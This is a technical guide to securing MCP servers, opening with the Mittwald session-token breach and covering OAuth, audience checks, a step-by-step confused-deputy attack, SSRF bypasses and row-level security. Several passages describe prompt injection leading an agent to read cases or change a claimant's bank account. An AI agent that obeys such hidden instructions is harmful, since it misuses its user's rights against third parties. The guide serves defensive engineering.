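Mittwald, a German web host, ran an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, its website control panel. In October 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in that server and read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token shows that a user has already logged in. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reported for The Record that the attacker compromised 56 customer projects and remained undetected for eight days.

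Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published an incident report on 7 November. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the report's timeline, and *Mittwald* (Cornelißen, 2026) continues it to 13 November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October | The attacker first tests the flaw |
| From 23 October | The attacker acts like an ordinary customer, opens test accounts and tries simple injection attacks |
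| 27 October | The attacker registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| 4 November | Mittwald notices unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account and switches off the MCP server |
| 5 November | Mittwald blocks affected projects, mStudio logins and SSH (remote command-line access), and brings in outside forensic experts |
| 6 November | Mittwald has examined the MCP server and 56 compromised projects; repeated scans find no others |
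| 7 November | mStudio and SSH access return |
| 12 November | Overnight, attackers exploit a flaw in the company's website; Mittwald shuts off mStudio, SSH and its customer centre again |
| 13 November | These services return, but the MCP server stays offline |

According to Mittwald, the attacker read no passwords. Each token gave access to mStudio with its owner's rights, including every project the owner could reach. One agency employee's token could therefore give access to many clients' websites. Two-factor authentication would not have stopped this, because a token represents a login that has already taken place (Cyberdine Systems, *Mittwald gehackt*, 2026).

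Cyberdine Systems, a Swiss web host, also reported signs that someone had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes from some projects. Mittwald is informing those customers individually and has found no sign that anyone has published customer data. After the second attack, it said it had detected no access to internal systems. As of 13 November, it had not said what the flaw was or whether it was in Mittwald's own code or in an MCP library. These findings come from the company's own investigation, with help from the outside experts.

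Mittwald revoked all session tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. This ended access through the stolen tokens, but the attacker could have created new SSH users or copied other passwords while inside a project. Mittwald therefore told anyone who had used the MCP server after 27 October to assume a compromise, delete unfamiliar keys and SSH users, and replace the credentials for databases, mail accounts and outside services in their projects. An operator who revokes only the stolen secret can miss others that the attacker found or created with it.

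If the tokens had expired after an hour, a customer who used the server once would have been exposed only briefly. But a customer who connected every day would have kept supplying fresh tokens during the eight days the attacker had access. Tokens with narrower permissions would have helped both customers. Cornelißen recommends limiting a token to particular projects or to read-only access where the provider allows it.

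Mittwald believes the attacker used AI tools. Meyer bases this on logs that sometimes show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script could be just as fast, and Martin reports that the company gave no other evidence and did not immediately respond when asked how it could tell AI from a script. The investigation found that the tokens were stolen, but the use of AI is only a suspicion. The attacker's speed also doesn't explain why the break-in lasted eight days. Mittwald says the attacker had disguised the preparations as normal customer activity.

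## Authenticating the callers

A server must know who its callers are to give them different levels of access. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what they may do. The MCP specification uses "authorization" for both and makes it optional, so the operator of a remote server has to choose among open access, static keys and OAuth.

### Open access, a static key or OAuth

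| Server | Open access | Static key | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: published statistics | Best choice, because anyone may read the data | Useful only for counting each user's calls | Makes people log in to read public figures |
| B: internal documents | Shows restricted documents to anyone who can reach the address | Works with one key per employee, but the company must manage every key | Best choice, because the company's normal login identifies each employee |
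| C: benefit cases | Exposes claimants' records | A stolen key works until someone revokes it | Best choice, because tokens expire soon and can separate reading from changing a case |

Server B must identify the employee making each call, because some documents are restricted. A key shared by all staff would not do this. Personal keys would, but the company would have to issue each one by hand and remember to cancel it when the employee left. With OAuth, employees log in as they do for other company systems, and closing an account stops it from getting new tokens. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that static keys are often used for single-user or manually configured servers but offer no standard way for users to log in and give consent across different clients.

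Server B would need a login even if it were reachable only from the company's network, because a contractor on the network, or an attacker using an SSRF flaw in another server, could still call it.

Some callers are programs with no user, such as a nightly job that looks for duplicate benefit cases. They don't need a static key either, because OAuth has a separate procedure, called client credentials, in which a program gets a token in its own name.

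### When a public-data server can stay open

Model Context Protocol's *Understanding Authorization in MCP* strongly recommends authorization if a server handles user-specific data, must record who did what, offers functions that require a user's consent, operates in a company with strict access rules, or limits usage per user. Open access is defensible when none of these applies and the server holds no credential for anything confidential. Server A meets these conditions as long as its tools only read published tables.

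An open server still needs protection against overload and misuse:

- a limit on calls from each network address and on calls in total;
- a maximum running time and result size for each query;
- narrow tools that can't write data or run commands;
- outbound connections only to the addresses it needs.

Each HTTP request includes the tool's name in a header, so a rate limiter can set a different limit for each tool. A limiter in front of server A could allow many calls to `get_statistic` but only a few to a tool that exports whole tables.

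Limits on calls per IP address are imprecise. Many people's agents may run on one AI company's computers and share a few addresses, so a strict limit could block all of them because of one heavy user. An attacker can also spread calls over many addresses. The statistics office could set a low limit for anonymous callers and offer a free key with a higher limit. It would not need OAuth for this, because it would use the key only to count calls.

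### Finding the authorization server

For server C, the agency needs the full OAuth flow, which involves three programs. The client requests access on the caseworker's behalf. Server C holds the data and checks tokens. An authorization server, often the organisation's existing login service, identifies the caseworker, asks for consent and issues the tokens.

Suppose that a caseworker's desktop client contacts server C for the first time. It has no token, so server C refuses the request:

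```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://cases.agency.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
                         scope="cases:read"
```

The header gives the address of a metadata document and the scope that the request needs. A scope is a named permission attached to an access token. The client fetches the document:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://cases.agency.example/mcp",
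  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.agency.example"],
  "scopes_supported": ["cases:read"]
}
```

If the refusal doesn't include the document's address, the client tries standard locations. It then fetches a second document, which comes from the authorization server and lists the addresses for logging in and getting tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* requires the `issuer` value in this second document to be identical to the address where the client started its search. Without that rule, an attacker's login service could publish metadata in the agency's name.

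Fetching URLs from a server's metadata exposes the client to server-side request forgery (SSRF), because a malicious server can put an internal address there. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to require HTTPS, block private network addresses and apply the same checks to redirects.

### Registering the client

The client also needs a client ID, which identifies it to the authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives the order in which a client should try the available methods:

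1. Use an ID that the organisation registered in advance.
2. Use a web address as the ID. The client's developer publishes a description of the client there, called a Client ID Metadata Document.
3. Send a description to the authorization server and receive a new ID. This is dynamic client registration, which MCP has deprecated.
4. Ask the user to enter the details.

The second method suits clients and servers that have had no previous contact. The document can be short:

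```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/mcp-client.json",
  "client_name": "Casework Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server checks that the client's ID matches the document's address and that the document lists the client's return address. These checks prove that somebody controls the website, but not which program on a laptop is using the ID. According to the Model Context Protocol, a malicious program could present the real client's ID and wait for the answer on a local port. The user would then see the real client's name on the consent page.

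Open services can accept any client's web address, while protected services can keep a list of trusted domains. The agency knows which clients its caseworkers use, so for server C it should register those clients in advance or accept only their developers' domains.

### Consent and the token

The client opens the caseworker's browser at the authorization server. In the request below, line breaks make the parameters easier to read:

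```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fmcp-client.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
  &scope=cases%3Aread
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcases.agency.example%2Fmcp
  &code_challenge=HASH_OF_SECRET
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=RANDOM_VALUE HTTP/1.1
Host: login.agency.example
```

The `resource` parameter names the server for which the client wants a token. The `code_challenge` is the hash of a random secret that the client has just created. After the caseworker logs in and agrees to let the client read cases, the authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code:

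```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback?code=CODE&state=RANDOM_VALUE&iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.agency.example
```

The `iss` value identifies the authorization server that issued the code. The client must compare this value with the issuer it recorded before it opened the browser, and stop if they differ. This prevents a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server gets the client to send the attacker a code issued by another server.

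The check works only if the authorization server sends `iss`, which MCP recommends but doesn't yet require. When `iss` is missing, the client is required to reject the response only if the server's metadata lists `iss` as supported. The agency should therefore turn on `iss` support in its authorization server.

Next, the client exchanges the code for a token and names server C again:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
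Host: login.agency.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&code=CODE
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fmcp-client.json
&code_verifier=SECRET
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcases.agency.example%2Fmcp
```

The authorization server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from the first request, so someone who intercepted only the code can't redeem it. This is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), and a client must stop if the authorization server doesn't announce support for it. PKCE doesn't stop a mix-up attack, because the client would send the secret to the attacker along with the code.

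The contents of the resulting token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.agency.example",
  "aud": "https://cases.agency.example/mcp",
  "sub": "caseworker-417",
  "scope": "cases:read",
  "exp": 1796378400
}
```

The token belongs to caseworker 417, allows reading and expires at 10:00 UTC on 4 December 2026. Its `aud` (audience) field identifies the one server that should accept it. Clients must send the `resource` parameter, but some authorization servers ignore it, so the agency has to confirm that its login service sets `aud` from that parameter. The Model Context Protocol tutorial uses a fixed audience but warns against doing so in production.

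### Checking the token on every request

The client now repeats its original request with the token:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: cases.agency.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_case
```

Before running the tool, server C has to check that an authorization server it trusts issued the token, that the token hasn't expired, that `aud` names server C and that the scopes cover `read_case`. It must repeat these checks on every request. A token must never appear in a web address, where logs and browser histories could record it.

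A server can verify a token's digital signature itself or query the authorization server to find out whether the token is still valid. Verifying the signature is faster, but a server that only checks signatures will accept a revoked token until the token expires. For server C, querying each time is worth the delay unless tokens last only a few minutes. Signature checks and one-hour tokens are reasonable for most of server B's documents.

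Under the Model Context Protocol, servers with authorization must not treat the identifier of unfinished work, such as a half-completed form, as proof of who is calling. Server C should store the form under both the identifier and the user ID from the verified token, so that a caseworker who guesses a colleague's identifier can't retrieve the form. An open server has no user ID to add, so it should use random identifiers that expire and should not store private data under them.

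### Asking for a further scope

The caseworker's token allows only reading. If the agent calls `update_case`, server C refuses and names the missing scope:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="cases:write",
                         resource_metadata="https://cases.agency.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
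```

The client then starts a step-up, which is a new authorization request for more permissions. It requests `cases:read` and `cases:write` together, because a token with only the new scope wouldn't allow the client to read cases. If the caseworker agrees, the client gets a new token and tries the call again. Clients should limit these retries so that a refusal doesn't lead to an endless series of consent pages.

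Step-up limits the damage from a stolen token. If a caseworker has only looked up cases, a thief who copies their token can't use it to change a bank account. This protection is lost if the client requests every scope at the start, which it may do by default. When the first refusal names no scope, the client asks for everything in `scopes_supported`. The agency should name the scope in each refusal and leave `cases:write` out of `scopes_supported`.

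A consent page is weak protection against prompt injection. If hidden instructions make the agent call `update_case`, the caseworker sees a genuine request from the agency's login service and may approve it out of habit. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) points out that OAuth records consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. The `cases:write` scope lets the client change cases in general, so the caseworker hasn't approved any particular change. The agency could make tokens with this scope expire within minutes, but it would still need a separate confirmation for each new bank account. Scopes also don't determine which claimants' records a caseworker may open.

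### Tokens issued for another service

Suppose the agency also runs a server for booking meeting rooms, which uses the same login service as server C. An attacker breaks into the booking server and collects the tokens that caseworkers send it. These tokens are genuine and haven't expired. If server C checks only the signature and expiry time, the attacker can use them to read benefit cases.

Checking the audience stops this attack because the stolen tokens list the booking server as their audience. Different scope names might also stop it, but they aren't a reliable defense because many servers could use the same general scope, such as `mcp:tools` in the Model Context Protocol tutorial.

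Dissanayaka calls this kind of audience confusion the most common exploit in production but gives no figures. It is dangerous however common it is, because one weak server could expose every other server that trusts the same login service.

Token passthrough adds a second mistake. For example, the company might let server B search an outside document service and simply forward each employee's token to it. This causes several problems:

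- If the document service accepts the token, the employee's client can call it directly and avoid any limits or checks on server B.
- The document service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- Server B may be unable to read a token meant for another service, so it can't tell which client is calling.
- An attacker who breaks into server B can use the tokens at the document service.

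Model Context Protocol forbids both mistakes, so server B needs a separate token from the document service's own authorization server.

### The confused deputy problem

Getting a separate token can create another weakness, the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker misuses the rights of another program, the deputy. Here the deputy is server B, which acts as a proxy between many MCP clients and the outside document service. Server B uses a single client ID with the document service, whichever MCP client an employee uses.

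An attack could proceed as follows:

1. An employee connects a legitimate client to server B and approves access on the document service's consent page. The service stores a cookie in the browser to remember that the employee approved server B.
2. An attacker registers a new client with server B and gives a return address on the attacker's website.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for the new client.
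4. The employee clicks the link. The document service finds the cookie, skips its consent page and sends a code to server B.
5. Server B redeems the code, creates a code of its own for the new client and sends it to the attacker's website.
6. The attacker exchanges this second code for a token and can use server B as the employee.

The employee gave consent, but for a different client. The document service can't distinguish the two clients because both requests used server B's client ID.

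Server B can prevent the attack by getting the employee's consent for each client itself, before it sends the browser to the document service. It must record which clients each employee has approved. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions requested and the address that will receive the code. Server B must also check that the return address in each request exactly matches the registered one.

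The order of the steps also matters. OAuth uses a random `state` value to match a login response to its request. If server B saved that value in the browser before the employee clicked "approve", an attacker could craft a link that skipped the consent page.

Per-client consent still depends on the employee reading the consent page. An attacker can give a client a familiar name, so the redirect URI is the better clue. The page is still needed without dynamic registration, because an attacker can also publish a Client ID Metadata Document. A list of trusted domains would help more.

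This architecture is common. Of the 119 servers with OAuth that Zhou and colleagues examined, 81 (68%) relied on outside services in this way, although that figure doesn't measure how many lacked the consent page. Server C avoids the problem as long as it reaches its data through its own database account.

### What older servers may lack

| Revision | Main change to authorization | What a server built for this revision may lack |
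|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authentication requirements for remote servers | Any check of who is calling |
| March 2025 | OAuth and PKCE for servers that use authorization | A check that each token names the server |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, metadata to find them, tokens for a named server | Support for step-up |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents and step-up | An authorization server that sends `iss`; independence from sessions |
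| July 2026 | Clients must check `iss` when it is present; no sessions | Possibly `iss` itself, which remains a recommendation |

The June 2025 revision of MCP made the biggest difference to security. Under the March 2025 rules, a server could issue its own tokens, and clients didn't have to say which server a token was for. Clients now have to name that server in a new `resource` parameter, which is meant to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The other main change was that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in (Parecki, 2025).

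Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, but the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, and it remains optional today. A server's protocol version therefore shows which rules its developers could have followed, but not whether the server has a login.

The July 2026 changes mostly concern clients and authorization servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now keep separate credentials for each authorization server and register again if a server switches to a new authorization server. Clients that register dynamically must also declare whether they are desktop or web applications. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that the changes clarify established OAuth practice and introduce no new concepts. An organisation with a modern login service may only need to adjust its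 settings.

Nwodo and Garg (2026) point out that removing sessions could require more work, because teams can no longer rely on an earlier connection to carry context. If an older version of server B identified the employee only during the opening handshake, its developers must change how it does so.

Dynamic registration will keep working for now, but the first MCP revision released on or after 28 July 2027 can remove it. An agency that depends on it has until then to move its clients to another method.

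### The July 2026 internet study

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested MCP servers on the public internet. Padilla gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and internet scanners, and sent each one an MCP handshake. A testing program with 34 modules then looked for flaws in the servers that answered. The searches ran on 15, 18, 21 and 24 July 2026.

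| Result | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 21,000 | MCP endpoints that a Censys search detected in May 2026 |
| 640 | Different servers that Padilla confirmed over the four searches |
| 414 | Confirmed servers that went through the full tests |
| 380 of 414 (91.8%) | Tested servers without OAuth |
| 68 | Flaws serious enough to report to developers |
| 193 of 464 (41.6%) | Servers confirmed on 21 July that had gone by 24 July |

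The 91.8% figure includes servers with static keys, so it isn't the share of servers that let everyone in, although Padilla reports that some of those keys were empty or predictable. In the search of 21 July, only 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. Padilla's discussion nevertheless refers to "the 91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers".

The sample also favours servers without OAuth. Padilla confirmed a server only if it successfully answered a handshake sent without a credential, and didn't test servers that replied with an authentication error. A server that follows the flow described above refuses the first request, so the study would have left it out.

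Zhou and colleagues give a better estimate of how common each method is. They found 7,973 live remote servers through two internet search engines and recorded how each handled authentication. About 41% required no authentication, 29% used static keys and 30% used OAuth.

The 68 flaws Padilla reported are more informative than the OAuth percentage. Nineteen were public when the study appeared, because the developers had acknowledged them or a 90-day waiting period had ended. Padilla was still withholding the other 49. One of the public flaws was in a document-search server that put the caller's text straight into a database query. Another was a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in a tool that fetched web addresses. Padilla inferred that the tool's server could reach its cloud provider's metadata service because the request took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the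 server tried to connect, but a failed connection could take just as long.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring a login, judging largely by their names, descriptions and arguments. Such a tool is dangerous on any open server, even one with only public data, because a stranger could use it to take over the machine.

Padilla takes the disappearance of 41.6% of the servers as a sign that developers deploy them without a security review. Many may have been temporary, since the study also mentions test runs, preview versions and developers' laptops going offline. A server that has disappeared hasn't necessarily been repaired and may return at another address. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, only nine had disappeared three days later.

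### Open by design or by mistake

Padilla's study doesn't separate servers that hold public data from those that hold internal or sensitive data. It would count both server A and an accidentally exposed copy of server C as lacking authentication, even though server A is working as intended and the copy of server C would expose claimants' health details and bank accounts. The 91.8% figure therefore can't be used to work out how many servers need a login and don't have one.

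Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The researchers don't give the size of their selection, so this one case can't be used to estimate how often servers without authentication expose sensitive data.

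Using OAuth doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Problems with dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. The sample doesn't represent all 2,428 servers with OAuth, because the researchers chose only those that offered dynamic registration and that outsiders could test. They excluded 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may well be safer.

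An operator can test whether its server is open by calling one of the server's read-only tools from outside the organisation's network without a credential. The call should succeed on server A. If it succeeds on server B or C, the operator should take that server offline and search its logs for strangers who made the same call.

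## Limiting what each tool call can reach

For every call, the server has to decide whether the user may use that tool to take that action on that record. After caseworker 417 has logged in to server C with a valid token issued for that server, it still has to check whether the caseworker's agent may open a colleague's case or change a claimant's bank account.

| Call from caseworker 417 | Scope in the token | Decision |
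|---|---|---|
| `read_case` for case 1182, the caseworker's own | `cases:read` | Allow |
| `read_case` for case 1183, a colleague's | `cases:read` | Refuse: wrong record |
| `update_case` for case 1182 | `cases:read` | Refuse: action not permitted |
| `update_case` for case 1182, new bank account | `cases:read`, `cases:write` | Hold until a person approves |

A server that checked only scopes would get the second call wrong. Model Context Protocol lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks in the server as a common mistake. The NSA reports that many MCP implementations have no login, and that those with one often don't distinguish between creating, reading, updating and deleting.

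The two refusals need different replies. For the missing scope, the server should start the step-up described earlier, because a new token would solve the problem. No new token would entitle the caseworker to case 1183, so the server should return an ordinary tool error, such as "no case with that number". It should return the same error when a case doesn't exist, so that callers can't find out which case numbers are in use.

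A server may also leave a tool out of the list it sends to callers who lack the scope for it. This keeps the model from trying calls that will fail, but any program can still call an unlisted tool by name, so the server still has to check the caller's scope on every call.

### A shared service account or the user's own permissions

Most servers fetch their data from another system that has its own access rules. If the server logs in with one service account for all callers, that system can't tell the callers apart. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP*, if an agent then deletes something, the log records the service account instead of the person behind the call. The server also has to reimplement the other system's permission rules in its own code.

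| | Shared service account | User's own permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which records a caller gets | The server's code | The data source |
| Effect of a missing check in the server | The caller can reach everything the account can | The caller can reach only their own records |
| Name in the data source's log | The service account | The user |
| Main cost | Copying the permission rules and keeping them current | The data source must be able to identify each user |

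For server A, a shared account that reads only published tables is the better choice, since every caller has the same rights.

Server B is harder to limit because a search index usually combines documents with different readers. The server should restrict the search to documents the employee may open before it ranks the results. If it searches everything and removes forbidden passages afterwards, the employee can still learn from the number of matches that a restricted document mentions a planned redundancy. The permissions also have to be current, because an employee who changed departments yesterday may have lost access to some folders.

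Two shortcuts identify the right user to the data source but create other problems. The server can store a personal token for each user, but it then holds many powerful credentials that rarely expire. It can also forward the user's session cookie, but according to tianpan.co, this works only while every system shares the same login domain.

Acting as the user keeps an agent out of other people's data, but the user's permissions may still be broader than the task needs. The NSA gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, where a user's blanket consent could give tools read and write access to both private and public repositories. The server therefore also has to limit what the agent can do with the user's own data.

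### Token exchange on server C

Server C can't forward the caseworker's token to the data source, because Model Context Protocol requires a separate token for that source. The specification doesn't define how a server should get that token on a user's behalf. Token exchange (RFC 8693) is a standard OAuth procedure for this, in which a server trades the token it received for a new one addressed to another service.

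To use it, the agency would put a small case-data service in front of the database and move the database password there from server C. When caseworker 417's agent asks for open cases at 09:15, server C first checks the token and then sends it to the login service that issued it:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.agency.example
Authorization: Basic SERVER_C_CREDENTIAL
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

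grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=CASEWORKER_TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fcase-data.agency.example
&scope=cases%3Aread
```

Server C proves its own identity in the `Authorization` header, so a thief who has only the caseworker's token can't make the exchange. The agency should configure the login service to refuse any scope that the original token lacks. The new token could contain:

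```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.agency.example",
  "aud": "https://case-data.agency.example",
  "sub": "caseworker-417",
  "act": { "sub": "case-mcp-server" },
  "scope": "cases:read",
  "exp": 1796376000
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the caseworker and `act` identifies the server acting for them, so the case-data service can log both. The token expires at 09:20. Server C may keep it for those five minutes to avoid a token exchange on every call, but must store it under the caseworker's ID, because a mix-up would show one caseworker another's cases.

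An attacker who took over server C could still exchange the tokens of caseworkers who connected during the break-in. With the database password, the attacker could read every case at once.

### A query that returns only the caseworker's own cases

The case-data service could add "and the caseworker is 417" to every query, but a developer might forget the condition in one of them. In PostgreSQL, the agency can put the rule in the database:

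```sql
ALTER TABLE cases ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_cases ON cases
  FOR SELECT TO case_reader
  USING (caseworker_id = current_setting('app.caseworker'));
```

The service logs in as `case_reader`, an account that can only read. For each request, it copies the caseworker's ID from the verified token into a setting that lasts for one transaction, and then runs the query:

```sql
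BEGIN;
SELECT set_config('app.caseworker', 'caseworker-417', true);
SELECT case_id, status FROM cases WHERE status = 'open';
COMMIT;
```

Suppose that the table holds four cases:

| Case | Caseworker | Status | Returned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1182 | caseworker-417 | open | Yes |
| 1183 | caseworker-502 | open | No: the policy removes it |
| 1190 | caseworker-417 | closed | No: the query asks for open cases |
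| 1204 | caseworker-417 | open | Yes |

The policy hides case 1183 even though the query doesn't mention the caseworker. If the service doesn't set the caseworker's ID, the query fails or returns nothing. The policy doesn't apply to database administrators or, by default, to the table's owner, so the service must not log in as either. A real agency would also need to let caseworkers see the cases of colleagues they are covering for, for example by having the policy check a table of temporary assignments.

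Hidden instructions can still make the agent read all of caseworker 417's cases, because the caseworker is allowed to see them. Limiting how many cases the agent can read per hour would slow this down.

### Narrow tools, database roles and parameter checks

The row policy would be useless if server C offered an `execute_sql` tool. A caller could include a command that sets `app.caseworker` to `caseworker-502` and then read that colleague's cases. A narrow tool leaves no room for this:

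```json
{
  "name": "list_my_cases",
  "description": "List the signed-in caseworker's own cases.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": { "type": "string", "enum": ["open", "closed"] },
      "limit": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50 }
    },
    "required": ["status"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The tool has no argument for the caseworker's ID. The ID comes from the token, so neither the model nor an attacker who influences the model can set it.

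The server has to check the arguments against this schema itself, because a caller can send anything. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs. The NSA recommends checking for malformed, missing, out-of-range and oversized values, and considering what each value will do in the program that receives it. In its example, a calculator tool accepts a valid sum, but an attacker uses an extra `context` parameter to make the tool read or write files. Removing parameters that a tool doesn't need is safer than trying to clean their values.

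After the check, the service should pass each value to the database as a bound parameter, separate from the query text. The database then treats the value as data even if it contains a command.

Separate database accounts protect against mistakes that these checks miss. `read_case` and `list_my_cases` should use `case_reader`, and `update_case` should use another account that can change only the address and bank account columns, so that a flaw in a reading tool can't alter a record. A read-only account can still sometimes make changes through a stored function that runs with the rights of the function's owner, so the agency should withdraw the account's access to such functions. A read-only account also doesn't limit how much a caller reads.

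Narrow tools support only the queries that their developers anticipated. An economist using server A may want to compare three tables in a way no tool supports. The statistics office could reasonably allow free-form queries on a separate copy of the published tables, with a read-only account, a time limit and a maximum result size, because the worst likely outcome is a slow server. When no tool on server C covers a question, developers should write a new tool and have it reviewed instead of allowing free-form queries.

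### Sandboxing the server

These checks are reliable only if the server runs the code its developers wrote. If an attacker takes over the process, only restrictions enforced outside it still apply. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system places on a program, such as which files it can open and which addresses it can contact.

The NSA recommends isolating each tool with operating system mechanisms (AppContainers on Windows, or seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux). It also advises explicitly denying a server access to any file system or internal network it doesn't need. Server C doesn't need access to staff files and needs to contact only the login service and the case-data service. A local program that converts PDF files needs access to one folder and no network connection. Enforcing those limits would also have blocked the hidden upload that Shi and colleagues found.

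The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients start local servers in a sandbox with minimal default access and let the user grant more, such as access to one directory. It also requires clients with one-click installation to show the user the full, exact start command and get their approval.

A sandbox can't distinguish between case records. If it lets server C contact the case-data service, an attacker who compromises server C can use that connection too, so the case-data service still has to check each caseworker's token.

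### Human approval and the read-only label

A call can pass every check and still be wrong. For example, caseworker 417 is allowed to change the bank account on case 1182, but a hidden instruction may have supplied the new account number.

In MCP, a server can answer a call with a request for more input, and the client repeats the call with the user's reply. But the client writes that reply, so the server can't verify that a person saw the question. Such a reply is good enough to settle which of two cases the user meant, but too weak to approve a payment change.

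Server C should store bank account changes as pending and ask for approval in the agency's ordinary case system, which the agent can't access. The approval page should show the claimant's name, the old account and the new one. The approval should cover only those values, so that a later call can't substitute another account. Caseworkers who see dozens of these pages a day will stop reading them, so the agency could let address changes through without approval and send a notice to the old address instead.

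Many clients use a label on the tool to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. A client may run a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true` without asking and show a warning for one marked as destructive. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should assume that a tool without these labels can make destructive changes, though they vary in how strictly they do so.

The usefulness of a label depends on who wrote it. During the design of these labels, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information that it can't trust. The specification's answer is that clients must treat labels as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. In practice:

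- A company can let labels on its own reviewed server decide which calls need confirmation.
- A label from an unreviewed third-party server shouldn't remove a confirmation step, because a dishonest publisher would use it for exactly that purpose.
- A correct label on a reading tool says nothing about the permissions of the server's account.

### Stopping forged requests step by step

Server A needs the full defence against server-side request forgery (SSRF) as much as server C does, because anyone can call it and the machine it runs on may be able to reach private systems.

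Model Context Protocol's guidance on SSRF concerns clients that fetch addresses during login. The same measures work for a tool that downloads tables for server A:

1. **Limit the destinations.** The safest tool accepts a table's name and builds the address itself. If callers must supply an address, the server should accept only HTTPS and only hosts on a short list.
2. **Resolve the host name and check every address it returns.** The text of a name doesn't show where it leads.
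3. **Block internal ranges.** These include private networks (addresses that begin with `10.`, `192.168.` or anything from `172.16.` to `172.31.`, and the IPv6 range `fc00::/7`), the machine itself (addresses that begin with `127.`, and `::1` in IPv6) and link-local addresses (those that begin with `169.254.`, and the IPv6 range `fe80::/10`), where cloud metadata services usually are. Developers should use a maintained library for this, because attackers can write `127.0.0.1` in other forms, such as `0x7f000001`.
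4. **Connect to the address that passed the check.** If the server looks up the name a second time, DNS rebinding can give it a different answer. It should still check the site's certificate against the original host name.
5. **Check redirects.** The server should turn off automatic redirects, put each new address through the first four steps and stop after a few.
6. **Send outbound traffic through a proxy.** A firewall should let the server contact only the proxy, which blocks internal destinations even if the server's code has a flaw.

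The first request below passes every step, and the other three fail at different steps:

| Address in the call | Result |
|---|---|
| `https://tables.stats.example/jobs.csv` | Allowed |
| `http://169.254.169.254/latest/meta-data/` | Refused in step 1: not HTTPS and not on the list |
| A listed partner's host that now resolves to `10.0.0.8` | Refused in step 3 |
| A listed host that redirects to `http://localhost:6379/` | Refused in step 5 |

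When a server uses a proxy, the proxy has to check addresses itself, because it normally looks up the host name and may connect to a different address from the one the server checked. The Model Context Protocol documentation names Smokescreen as a proxy built to prevent this. The NSA suggests Squid or tinyproxy, with rules for specific addresses and access methods.

Server C has to contact the case-data service on the agency's internal network, so a complete ban on internal addresses would stop it from working. The agency should make that one destination a fixed exception, which should never apply to an address supplied in a call. On server A, the statistics office can also give the machine no cloud permissions, so that a forged request to the metadata service would return no useful keys, the main target of such an attack.

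### State handles after the end of sessions

The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server tracks unfinished work through an identifier called a state handle. If caseworker 417 starts a long form, server C might return `form_8Kq2` for the model to send back.

Sessions were a poor place to keep such a form anyway. Alexander (2026) explains in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that some clients opened a new session for every tool call, and others kept one session for as long as the application ran. In the first case, a form could disappear before the next call, and in the second, it could become visible in an unrelated conversation.

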